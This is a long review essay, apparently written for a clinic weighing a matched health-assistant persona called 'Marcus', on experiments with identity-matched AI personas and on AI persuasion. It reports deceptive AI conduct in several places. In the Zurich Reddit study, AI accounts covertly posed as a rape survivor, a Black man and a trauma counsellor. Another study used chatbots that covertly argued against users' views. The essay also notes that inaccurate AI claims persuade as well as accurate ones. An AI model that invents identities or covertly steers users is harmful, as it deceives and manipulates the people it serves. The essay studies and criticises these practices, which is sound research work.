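A patient may respond to Marcus's face even though it reveals almost nothing about the software behind it. People are polite to computers they know have no feelings, so they might also warm to a computer persona that resembles them. Researchers have tested this with matched faces, personalities, dialects and life stories.

The experiments differ in what they measure. A patient might like Marcus without trusting him, trust him without acting on his advice, or act on the advice without getting any healthier. The clinic wants lower blood pressure, so the later steps matter most to it. Researchers can measure liking with a short questionnaire, but they would need months to measure health.

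### Matched faces

In an early experiment, *Racial mirroring effects on human-agent interaction in psychotherapeutic conversations*, Liao, He and He (2020) gave a mental health chatbot several personas with strong visual signs of race. They randomly assigned 212 people to a persona of their own race, a persona of another race, or a control group. Matching affected how close people felt to the chatbot, how satisfied they were, how comfortable they felt disclosing personal matters, and whether they wanted to continue.

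*Design and Evaluation of a Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Liao, 2021) complicated that result with a larger experiment. It tested nine personas on about 400 people: a man and a woman from each of four racial groups, and a robot called Robbie. Participants rated their working alliance with the persona, a measure from therapy research of how well client and therapist work together. The average was 3.49 when the persona shared their race and 3.36 when it was of another race. Feelings of closeness also differed slightly, at 3.47 and 3.26.

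A second analysis in the same dissertation, which examined different outcomes and adjusted for different factors, found no significant effect across all participants. It found one only among the 165 White participants. The results for Black, Asian and Latino participants were inconclusive, possibly because those groups were small. This is a problem for supporters of matched personas, because their case is mainly about communities that institutions have served badly.

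The matched personas did better than the mismatched ones, but neither analysis showed a clear advantage over Robbie, the robot. Among White participants, average satisfaction was 3.52 with Robbie, 3.48 with a matched persona and 3.30 with a mismatched one. The experiment is therefore better evidence against showing patients a persona of another race than for showing them one of their own, since the clinic could avoid a mismatch just as well by leaving out the picture.

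A match may even make people less open. White participants felt slightly less comfortable disclosing personal matters to a persona of their own race than to Robbie or to a persona of another race. Liao suggests that they worried more about how someone like themselves would judge them. Most of the 16 people interviewed for the dissertation found it easier to open up to the chatbot than to a therapist, friends or family, largely because it wasn't human and couldn't judge them. A patient who has been skipping his pills might admit it more readily to a plain text assistant than to one that looks like a man from his church.

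When Liao asked participants which personas they would choose, Black participants picked Ebony, the Black woman, about seven times as often as chance would predict. But the experiment couldn't show that Black participants got more out of talking to a persona like her. It also used a scripted chatbot whose replies many interviewees found generic, so a match might have a different effect with a modern language model.

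Another persona called Ebony appeared in a more recent trial on breast cancer screening. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design of a culturally tailored...*, showed animated mock-ups of a chatbot to 494 Black women aged 40 to 74. Four versions featured a Black woman who was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and who wrote either politely or directly. The fifth had no name or picture and never used the first person. The women rated, from 1 to 5, their trust in the chatbot and how likely they would be to use it to book a mammogram.

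| Version | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 |

Overall, the five versions did not differ significantly in trust or intention. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 29% of the time for trust and 7% of the time for intention. The polite doctor scored significantly higher than the version with no persona on both measures, but the researchers made several such comparisons, which made it more likely that one would look significant by chance. The trial was also slightly smaller than planned, so it could have missed a small benefit.

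Even if the polite doctor had clearly outperformed the version with no persona, that would not have shown that her race mattered. The version with no persona was deliberately impersonal, and one woman complained that it seemed "so cold", so any friendly doctor might have improved on it. The earlier trial of ALEX, the animated clinician, is more informative because it varied the clinician's race, and a match made no significant difference.

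An average near zero can also hide strong reactions in opposite directions. One woman in the breast-screening trial wrote, "Finally someone with melanin features." Sixteen others called the name Ebony stereotypical, inappropriate, patronising or offensive, and one would have preferred "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan". A member of an earlier focus group had suggested the name, and the founder of a Black breast cancer organisation had chosen the picture. Community members can therefore help design a persona that others in the community dislike.

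The race of a persona can also affect people who don't share it. GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people negotiated the price of a stay in New York with one of three bots that differed only in whether their cartoon avatar looked Black, Asian or White. People rated the Black avatar highest for warmth and competence, and those who dealt with it were more satisfied. The researchers had predicted the opposite, based on research into stereotypes between people. They suggest that participants were surprised to see a Black man negotiating for a business, and so judged him more favourably.

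This result weakens the worry that people who picture AI as White will find Marcus less authoritative. It also shows how easily a study could mistake a persona's general appeal for an effect of matching. If everyone rates a Black avatar highly, high ratings from Black users are not evidence that shared identity matters. A proper test needs users and personas from more than one group, but the breast-screening trial had only Black participants and Black personas.

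### Matched personalities

A persona can resemble its user without implying anything about race. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, ran three experiments in which people chatted with two versions of a language model and then rated each on six statements, such as "I enjoyed our conversation". The researchers averaged the ratings into an affiliation score from −2 to +2.

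In the first experiment, 89 people talked to an anxious version of GPT-4 and a calm one. Most preferred the calm version, which averaged 0.61 against −0.20 for the anxious one. But more anxious people tended to feel closer to the anxious version, with a correlation of 0.30. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In the second experiment, with 97 people, more extroverted people tended to feel closer to an extroverted version, with a similar correlation of 0.28. Introverts felt no closer to the introverted version than other people did.

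In the third experiment, 100 participants filled in a questionnaire that measured five broad personality traits. Each then met two GPT-4.1 personas, one with the participant's own scores and one with those scores reversed, so a sociable, easy-going person would also meet a withdrawn, irritable chatbot. The matched persona had the higher affiliation score, and 64% of participants felt closer to it.

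This effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d = 0.57) and considerably larger than any found in the experiments on matched faces. Cohen's d is measured in standard deviations, like the Hedges' g in the reviews of adapted programmes.

Part of the preference for a chatbot that copies the user's personality probably comes from pleasantness rather than resemblance. The copies wrote far more positive messages than the versions with reversed personalities (d of about 1), and the preference for the copy was strongest among agreeable and extroverted people. Their reversed versions would be disagreeable or withdrawn, which almost anyone might like less. A fairer test would compare the copy with an equally pleasant chatbot that had a different personality.

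The score also exaggerates the effect on liking. Two of its six statements were about whether the chatbot seemed similar to the participant or different, so a higher score partly means people noticed the resemblance. Still, pleasantness can't explain why anxious people responded better to a gloomy, worried chatbot than other people did. That result is the best evidence in these experiments that resemblance has some effect of its own.

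In Brandt and Wang's study, however, quietly mirroring people's writing style made them less satisfied. Personality and writing style are different, but the two results together suggest that resemblance does not reliably please people.

An assistant can be dry or cheerful to match a patient's personality without suggesting, as Marcus's face does, that it belongs to the patient's community. If most of the rapport comes from manner, the clinic could get most of it without using that face.

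### Matched dialects

The experiment by Basoah and colleagues is more useful than most because it recorded what people did as well as how they felt. It involved 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, which is used mainly by LGBTQ+ people and draws heavily on Black drag and ballroom culture. Each person watched two short videos designed to test attention and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of a woman's watch.

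For each question, a simulated assistant suggested an answer. Participants could press a button to accept it or work out the answer themselves. The assistant wrote in Standard American English for one video and in the participant's dialect for the other. The researchers told participants they would earn points for accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, which gave them a reason to think before pressing the button.

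The study used phrases prepared in advance instead of live conversations with a model. The researchers started with friendly, moderately confident phrases in standard English and had GPT-4 translate them. For Queer slang, they told it to imitate celebrities such as RuPaul. They then asked checkers to identify the dialect of each phrase and kept only those that at least four out of five recognised.

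Writing the replies in advance prevented chance differences in wording between participants, but it also meant the assistant could not adjust to each person as a human speaker would. Keeping only the most recognisable phrases may have made the dialect heavier than most people would use when answering a question about a watch.

The table shows which version did better on each measure and the size of the difference (d). It leaves out the nearly one in five participants who did not perceive the assistant as using the intended dialect. Social presence means a sense of connection with the assistant.

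| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance (share of suggestions used) | Standard English, 0.12 | No significant difference |
| Trust | Standard English, 0.19 | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard English, 0.20 | No significant difference |
| Lower frustration | Standard English, 0.21 | Standard English, 0.25 |
| Social presence | No significant difference | Slang, 0.23 |
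| Overall preference | Standard English, 0.44 | No significant difference |

The researchers had predicted that people would trust, like and use the assistant more when it spoke their dialect. Among African American English speakers, scores were instead higher for standard English on nearly every measure, though the differences were small. For reliance (d = 0.12), the average score for standard English would be higher than about 55% of the scores for the dialect, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For overall preference (d = 0.44), the figure is about 67%.

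Speakers of African American English clearly preferred the assistant that used standard English, but they used the other assistant's answers almost as often. A survey of preferences alone would have overstated how much dialect affected their decisions.

The Queer slang results show that a match can create a feeling of connection without adding trust. Almost a third of these participants' comments expressed positive feelings about the slang version, and one participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" But the participants trusted it no more than the standard version and found it more frustrating. One pointed out that even people who use the slang don't talk that way constantly.

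Comments from Black participants suggest several reasons for their reaction. Some thought the dialect sounded unnatural or mocking. One disliked the idea of AI using it "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black." Others found standard English clearer, more professional or what they expected from an AI. A few described the dialect as improper English, a judgment that reflects its low status in schools and offices more than the assistant's behavior.

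These explanations would lead to different decisions. If the problem was a clumsy imitation, better writing could fix it. If people object to a company using their dialect at all, better writing would not help, though giving the community control might. If they want a formal answer to a factual question, they might still welcome the dialect in a conversation about family or illness. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and some participants probably had more than one reason.

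The result is a serious reason not to give the clinic's assistant a marked African American dialect by default. It applies much less to the everyday register in the clinic's second version, which uses phrases familiar to almost any American, such as "That's running high." It also applies little to translation for people who can't easily read English, because everyone in this experiment could understand both versions.

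### Claimed experience

The In-group Persona Agent goes further than a face or dialect by claiming to have been through what the user is going through. Oh and colleagues matched it to a user's worry about work rather than to race or community. It works in four steps:

1. A first chatbot asks what is worrying the user. After every two turns, the system checks whether it knows enough, and asks more questions if it doesn't.
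2. The system writes five personas. Each shares the user's worry but differs in details such as age or job, and the system leaves out any traits that the user has not mentioned.
3. The user reads the personas' backgrounds and picks one.
4. The chatbot plays that persona for the rest of the conversation, drawing on an invented story of how it dealt with a similar problem.

A computer science student worried about finding work might talk to an AI persona presented as a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. In one real exchange, the persona told a user that it had made its work more visible to senior managers and won a promotion.

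The researchers recruited 210 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to three groups of 70. The first group talked to a chatbot with no persona. The second talked to a chatbot that also had no persona but could make brief personal remarks not tailored to the user, such as that it admired cardiology. The third used the full In-group Persona Agent. All three versions ran on GPT-4o and discussed participants' real career concerns. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check or went off topic, the groups had 54, 59 and 57 members.

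Participants rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | No persona | General personal remarks | In-group persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to me | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| Feeling of a bond | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |
| Engagement | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.56 |
| Would continue talking in future | 4.15 | 4.03 | 4.82 |

The gains in relevance and bond are large for a short conversation. General remarks hardly helped, so the gains did not come simply from the chatbot talking about itself. But the persona only moved people from mostly denying any bond to roughly neutral, with an average rating of 4.26, barely above the midpoint of the scale. Of the seven user-experience ratings, only engagement showed a statistically reliable rise across the three groups.

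Oh and colleagues also examined whether users shared more about themselves. They had GPT-4o score every message from 0 to 3 for how personal it was, and counted scores of 2 or more as deep disclosure. Users replied with a deep disclosure 62% of the time after the persona made one, and 25% of the time after its other messages. With the chatbot that made general remarks, the figures were 43% and 45%, so its disclosures had no such effect.

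Overall, the persona didn't get people to reveal more. Users' messages in the main conversation scored an average of 0.78 with the persona, 0.90 with no persona and 1.11 with general remarks. The persona seems to have affected when people opened up rather than how much. Even that is uncertain, because the model controlled when it told its own story. If it told it mainly when the conversation was already personal, users might have made their next disclosure anyway.

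Another weakness of the experiment, which the researchers acknowledge, is that only the persona group chose whom to talk to. Brandt and Wang's experiment with avatars suggests that choosing can increase rapport by itself. Randomly assigning some users one of the five personas would show how much of the benefit came from the choice.

The stories also contained tailored advice. A user who hears how someone in the same position won a promotion gains a possible tactic as well as a companion. The clinic could offer the same information without inventing a past by writing, "Some people who stopped taking these pills found that a different dose helped." No group in the experiment received advice in that form, so the gains might come from the relevant examples rather than the claim to have lived through them.

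The closeness of the match may not have been what mattered. Among people who talked to a persona, how closely its background matched theirs had a correlation of only 0.11 with how relevant they found it. This evidence is weak because nearly all the personas matched their users fairly well, which left little variation to study. About three-quarters of participants were White and only 8% were Black, so the experiment can't show how Black users would respond to a persona that claimed to be Black.

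Ebony's claim to be a breast cancer survivor was less well received. On average, women rated their intention to use the two survivor versions at 3.48, almost the same as for the version with no persona, while the doctor versions scored 3.72. Several objected to the claim itself. One wrote, "She is just a chatbot," and another said it made the chatbot seem "a little untrustworthy".

The career personas may have avoided this reaction because users had just picked one of five characters the system offered, so they could treat the story as a role. Ebony appeared unrequested and claimed to have had cancer. Marcus's life story is closer to hers, because the clinic chose it and it concerns an illness. Letting the patient pick Marcus from a menu might make the story less jarring, but Oh and colleagues warn that in medical settings a persona that feigns experience could create undue trust or discourage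 people from seeking professional help.

### Whether users know it is a machine

Most of these experiments made it clear to participants that they were dealing with software. Castiello and colleagues told participants beforehand that both partners were AI chatbots, and Basoah and colleagues told theirs they would interact with a language model agent. The rapport that matching created in the personality experiments therefore did not depend on deceiving people about what they were talking to.

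But people learned that their chat partner was software shortly before they chatted, so the experiments show less about an assistant that texts patients for months. A patient who joined the service last winter may no longer keep in mind that Marcus is software, especially if the messages arrive among texts from family.

Users can wonder whether a persona is human even when it is obviously artificial. One of Liao's interviewees found some of the replies from Robbie, the robot, so fitting that she wondered, "is this a bot or is this human?" Others said that knowing it was a machine kept them from feeling understood, however well it listened. But knowing this also made it easier for people to confess things. An operator that left users unsure whether a persona was a machine might therefore make them feel more understood but lose some of the frankness that makes a chatbot useful.

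People can also know that the messenger is a machine and still believe there is a person behind it. One woman in the breast-screening trial suggested that Ebony introduce herself as a real survivor who was using a chatbot to pass on her message. That would be honest if such a woman existed and had agreed. Users may also want to know whether the survivor's story is true, and they can't learn that from a label saying "AI."

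### From liking to better health

The experiments with matched personas have measured the early steps towards better health much more often than the later ones.

| Outcome | Who measured it | Effect of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Liking and rapport | Liao; Castiello and colleagues; Oh and colleagues | Usually higher, though not clearly higher than with a robot |
| Trust | Basoah and colleagues; Langevin and colleagues | Lower with African American English, otherwise no clear overall difference |
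| Intention to act | Langevin and colleagues; the trial of ALEX | No significant overall difference |
| Reliance | Basoah and colleagues | Slightly lower with African American English, no significant difference with Queer slang |
| Health | None of these experiments | Unknown |

Supporters could reply that the early steps lead to the later ones, and there is some evidence for this. In the breast-screening trial, women whose trust in the chatbot was one point higher were about 16 percentage points more likely to say they were "very likely" to use it. The analysis adjusted for how comfortable the women were with chatbots, but this is still a correlation, and it may partly mean that women who already liked chatbots gave high answers to both questions.

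The connection between feelings and behaviour looks weaker. Among African American English speakers in the dialect experiment, satisfaction with the dialect version had a correlation of 0.29 with reliance on it. If that correlation were entirely causal, a persona that raised satisfaction by half a standard deviation would raise reliance by only about 0.15 standard deviations (0.29 × 0.5). For Queer slang, where the correlation was 0.44, the rise would be about 0.22. Both figures are probably too high, since some of the correlation must have other causes.

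Relying more on Marcus helps the patient when Marcus correctly reminds him to take his pill, but harms him when Marcus gets the dose wrong. Basoah and colleagues counted how often people accepted suggestions, which doesn't show whether they accepted the right ones. The useful measure for a health assistant is appropriate reliance, meaning that people accept good advice and question bad advice.

Getting users to check sources is one way to encourage this. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust...*, had 57 people look up health information with one of two personas that differed in warmth and formality. Neither persona matched the user's identity, but the persona's design influenced how often people used the source pages. Researchers could use the same measure to test whether patients check Marcus's advice more or less often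 than the plain assistant's.

The largest gap is in evidence on health outcomes. None of these experiments measured blood pressure, and the breast-screening trial did not track which women had a mammogram. Most participants also had only one short session. A patient's first impression of Marcus might fade as the novelty wears off, or grow stronger over hundreds of messages. To find out, the clinic would have to give some patients Marcus and others a plain assistant with the same local knowledge, then compare their prescription refills and blood pressure after six months or a year.

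## Whether matching makes people easier to persuade or mislead

Opponents of matched personas fear that patients who trust Marcus because he seems to be one of them may also trust him when he is wrong, or when his advice serves the clinic better than it serves them. Supporters want Marcus to be persuasive so that the patient takes his pill. Both sides assume that a matched persona changes what people believe or do, but experiments so far have found effects on rapport much more often than on trust or reliance.

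An AI system can use what it knows about someone to tailor its message, for example by explaining to a bus driver how a pill might affect him on a long shift. It can also match the messenger to the person, by changing who seems to be speaking. Most research on "personalised" AI persuasion tests tailoring, so it provides little evidence about the effect of Marcus's name, face or life story.

### The Zurich experiment

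Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, even partly, they award it a "delta". Deltas give researchers a public record of persuasion outside paid surveys.

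Some of the accounts used invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Another posed as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

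The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, explains how the system produced each comment:

1. It skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.
3. In the personalised condition only, a language model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
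4. The system generated 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament.
5. One of the accounts posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

A researcher also checked every comment for harmful content. The team commented on 1,061 posts, then excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Condition | What the model had to work with | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
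|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the guessed traits of its author | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Generic | The post | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Community style | The post, plus training on past comments that had earned deltas | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Human baseline | Ordinary users' direct replies | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

Personalised comments did about as well as generic ones. They differed by roughly one percentage point, and the two intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that guessing an author's traits helped.

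The AI comments did far better than the average human reply, but the comparison favoured them. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, while the human baseline included every hasty reply on the forum. The researchers also dropped more than half of the posts, and people who deleted their posts may have differed from those who didn't. Still, the personalised comments ranked in the 98th percentile among users with long records of changing minds.

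### What the invented identities contributed

The experiment can't show that the false identities caused this success, because the researchers randomised what the model knew and how it was trained, but not whether a comment claimed an identity. To find out whether "as a Black man" earned any deltas, they would have had to write the same argument with and without those words and randomly choose which version to post.

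After the forum's moderators released the comments, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of them. They found that 42.9% claimed an identity in the first person, a broad category that covers jobs as well as race or trauma. About 65% of comments appealed to personal experience, but only 4% to formal credentials.

The released data do not show which condition produced each comment, so no one can check whether personalised comments claimed identities more often. Even a complete record would not by itself isolate the effect of these claims, because they were not randomly assigned. If the models posed as survivors mainly in discussions of sexual violence, the success rate of those comments would partly reflect how willing people are to change their minds on that subject.

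The community-style condition came closest to testing a match. It used a model trained on the forum's own successful comments, which should have sounded the most like a member, but it earned only about half as many deltas as the generic comments. The training may have weakened the model's arguments as well as changed its style, and this condition used a single model while the other two used a mix of three. Still, the AI evidently didn't need to imitate the forum's regulars to persuade them.

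Some of the invented identities didn't match the reader's. If a White reader is persuaded by an invented Black man who criticises Black Lives Matter, it is probably because the man seems to know the subject at first hand and to be speaking against his own side. Those impressions give him authority even though he doesn't resemble the reader. Marcus, in his story about skipping his pills, would both resemble the patient and seem to speak from experience, so even a clear effect of the story would not prove that shared identity was responsible.

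### The response to the experiment

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment ended, and the moderators told the forum's members on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch reports that the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics" and rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low risk.

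A moderator objected specifically to statements such as "I am a sexual assault survivor". This objection holds even if the false identities persuaded no one, because people who believed them were still deceived, and some readers now wonder whether genuine survivors who post on the forum are bots.

Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish, and that the university promised a stricter ethics review that would involve online communities beforehand. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* adds that the researchers apologised to the community and permanently stopped using the data. The success rates therefore come from a short summary, and other researchers never had a full paper to examine.

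### Tailoring the message

Two earlier studies, both summarised in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), suggested that tailoring makes AI much more persuasive. In experiments led by Sandra Matz with 1,788 people, ChatGPT's messages had more influence when it adapted them to the recipient. In a study led by Francesco Salvi, the odds of persuading an opponent were 81% higher for GPT-4 with personal information than for human debaters without it. But that comparison changes both the debater and the information, so the whole difference can't be attributed to tailoring.

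In Dalmiere and colleagues' own experiment, texts that GPT-4 had personalised for their readers changed political opinions no more than a neutral text did. The experiment didn't include GPT-4 texts without personalisation, so it can't show how much the personalisation contributed.

The largest test is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways:

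- They gave the model the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it.
- They trained the model on conversations that included details such as age, gender and party.
- They used a second model to pick the replies most likely to persuade that person.

On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Strategy mattered more. When the researchers told the model to focus on facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they simply told it to be as persuasive as possible.

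One of the less successful strategies was deep canvassing, in which human campaigners listen without judging and exchange personal stories with voters. Models told to use it did worse than models given the simple instruction. A technique that depends on personal connection may be much less effective when the campaigner is a machine.

Political opinions may be unusually hard to change because people have often held them for years. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested tailoring and warmth on 407 people, using a fictional scenario they had no prior knowledge of or opinions about. The cues that affected how far people were persuaded had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the assistant. People who trusted the assistant more relied on it more, but neither tailoring nor warmth worked by raising trust.

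### What makes AI persuasive

Tailoring explains little of what makes these systems persuasive, so something else must explain the rest. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The AI moved their opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared.

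Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. This restricted version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, even though participants rated it 7.5 points out of 100 more human-like.

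Some of that information was false, and participants were bad at noticing. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

An AI can therefore mislead people without any persona. A plain assistant that repeatedly and confidently gives the patient wrong information is already dangerous, and Marcus adds to the danger only if his identity makes the patient less careful.

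The 2026 experiments also measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The effects on opinion also faded, and the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

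All of these persuaders were strangers to the people they persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. For example, the barber on Fifth might still persuade his own customers more effectively than the AI.

### Persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a longer relationship. Their 3,160 participants first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks, during which their average trust in it rose slightly. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly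 persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no measure of support, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage suitable conversations, basic income never came up for 40% of its users. But lack of opportunity can't explain the whole difference, because even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.60). Most of that 60% saw only a few passing mentions of basic income, much less than a full conversation about it.

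This result is reassuring about a general chatbot that slips politics into its replies to requests for travel plans, but less so about the clinic's assistant, Marcus. The patient already writes to Marcus about his blood pressure, so the assistant doesn't have to find a way to raise the subject.

A smaller test within the same study is more like the clinic's situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. A health assistant that slants its advice on the subject it was built to discuss could have a similar effect, even without a matched persona.

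### Changing the messenger

None of these experiments varied who the AI seemed to be. Before language models were common, the political scientist Kevin Munger varied the apparent identity of Twitter accounts in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017). He found 242 White men who had directed a racist slur at other users, and replied to them from accounts he controlled, reminding each man that his language hurt real people. Each account seemed to belong to either a White man or a Black man, and had either many followers or few.

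Only the White account with many followers clearly reduced the men's use of the slur. Shared race seems to have helped when the speaker also had status. But the men probably thought the accounts were real people, and the message was a rebuke about racism. A speaker's race is likely to matter more on that subject than on blood pressure.

Experiments on party affiliation found a larger effect of group identity. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge welfare policies. When he told them which party supported a policy, they sided with their own party almost regardless of how generous the policy was, and denied that the party had influenced them. This supports the worry that a group cue can sway people without their noticing.

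Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) later tested American partisans on 24 issues, and their results suggest that such cues don't stop people from considering arguments. A party leader's position often influenced partisans more than arguments and evidence did, but the arguments were about as persuasive when their leader took the opposite position. A party's endorsement is also a reasonable clue to whether its supporters will like a policy, whereas Marcus's race doesn't help anyone judge whether a dose is correct.

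The closest test with a chatbot varied the nationality of the company said to have made it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate either government surveillance or social media with a chatbot that argued against their view. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, but they told participants it was either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one.

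Before the debate, participants trusted the supposedly Chinese chatbot's intentions less than the supposedly American one's, though they expected both to be equally competent. Yet the Chinese one changed their minds about as much. They made similar numbers of concessions and counterarguments to each, and further tests mostly suggested that any difference was small.

This is the best evidence available that people can trust a chatbot less because of its group and still accept its arguments. It suggests that Marcus's identity might affect how the patient feels about him more than what the patient believes. But the label described the company that made the chatbot, which never claimed to be American or Chinese itself. The chatbot also relied on arguments that people could judge for themselves. A patient who can't check a dose may depend much more on his impression of whoever recommends it.

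### Chatbots that represent a party

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot that represented the opposing political party made people feel warmer towards that party. This was the reverse of identity matching. Partway through the study, the researchers changed the chatbots' instructions to stop them from claiming to be human.

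Two of the experiments compared a Republican chatbot with one that debated whether cats or dogs are better. All the participants were Democrats.

| | Earlier instructions | Later instructions |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot is | An American consumer who identifies with the party | A bot representing the views of such a person |
| Claims to be human | Not mentioned | Forbidden, including claims to have a family or a job |
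| Manner | Informal | Informal, with stories, humour and admissions of its own side's mistakes |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2-mini |
| Length of chat | Ten minutes | Five minutes |
| People compared | 442 | 1,104 |
| Gain in warmth towards Republicans, out of 100 | 12.2 points (d = 0.58) | 9.8 points (d = 0.46) |

Most of the effect remained when the chatbot had to be open about being an AI. The comparison can't show how much pretending to be human had added, because the researchers also changed several other things. The shorter chats could explain the whole drop, or the new instructions to be funny and fair-minded could have hidden a larger one.

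In another experiment, with Democrats and Republicans, the later instructions also affected behaviour. After talking to the opposing party's chatbot, 67% of participants chose a real conversation with someone from that party rather than spending three minutes writing about their own death, compared with 61% after the chat about pets. But the gain in warmth had mostly disappeared a week later, and the remaining difference (d = 0.05) could easily be due to chance.

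These results suggest that a system can describe a group's views without pretending to belong to the group. But an openly artificial persona can still misrepresent the people it stands for. GPT-4o's Republican persona scored 3.08 on a questionnaire about environmental attitudes, scored from 1 to 5, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. Its Democratic persona scored 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15. Talking to the exaggerated Republican persona still made Democrats' beliefs about Republicans more accurate, because their original guesses were even further off. Someone who already understood the group could end up with a less accurate view of it.

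### Whether an AI label protects people

Labelling a persuasive persona as AI may not make it safe. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports the finding in its title for political messages. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt that people will dismiss arguments once they know an AI wrote them.

This may be because a good argument is just as good when a machine writes it, so the label gives readers little reason to change their minds back. A label might weaken the effect of Marcus's life story more. Some women's objections to the chatbot that claimed to have survived breast cancer suggest this, but studies of labelled political messages don't test it.

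Knowing that the other party is an AI can even make people more willing to listen. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked 608 partisans to choose between a three-minute chat with a political opponent and reflecting on their own death. They adjusted the length of the reflection until each person found the two about equally unpleasant. That length averaged 9.65 minutes when the opponent was human and 5.06 minutes when it was an AI. Labeling an AI as an AI could therefore increase its influence by getting people to start a conversation they would otherwise avoid.

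### Good advice and bad advice

The most important experiment not yet done would test whether a matched persona makes people more likely to accept bad advice, and whether that increase is as large as the increase for good advice. The studies of tailoring and AI labels don't vary the persona's identity, and the studies that do vary it mostly measure feelings, intentions or political opinions, which have no correct answers to score people against.

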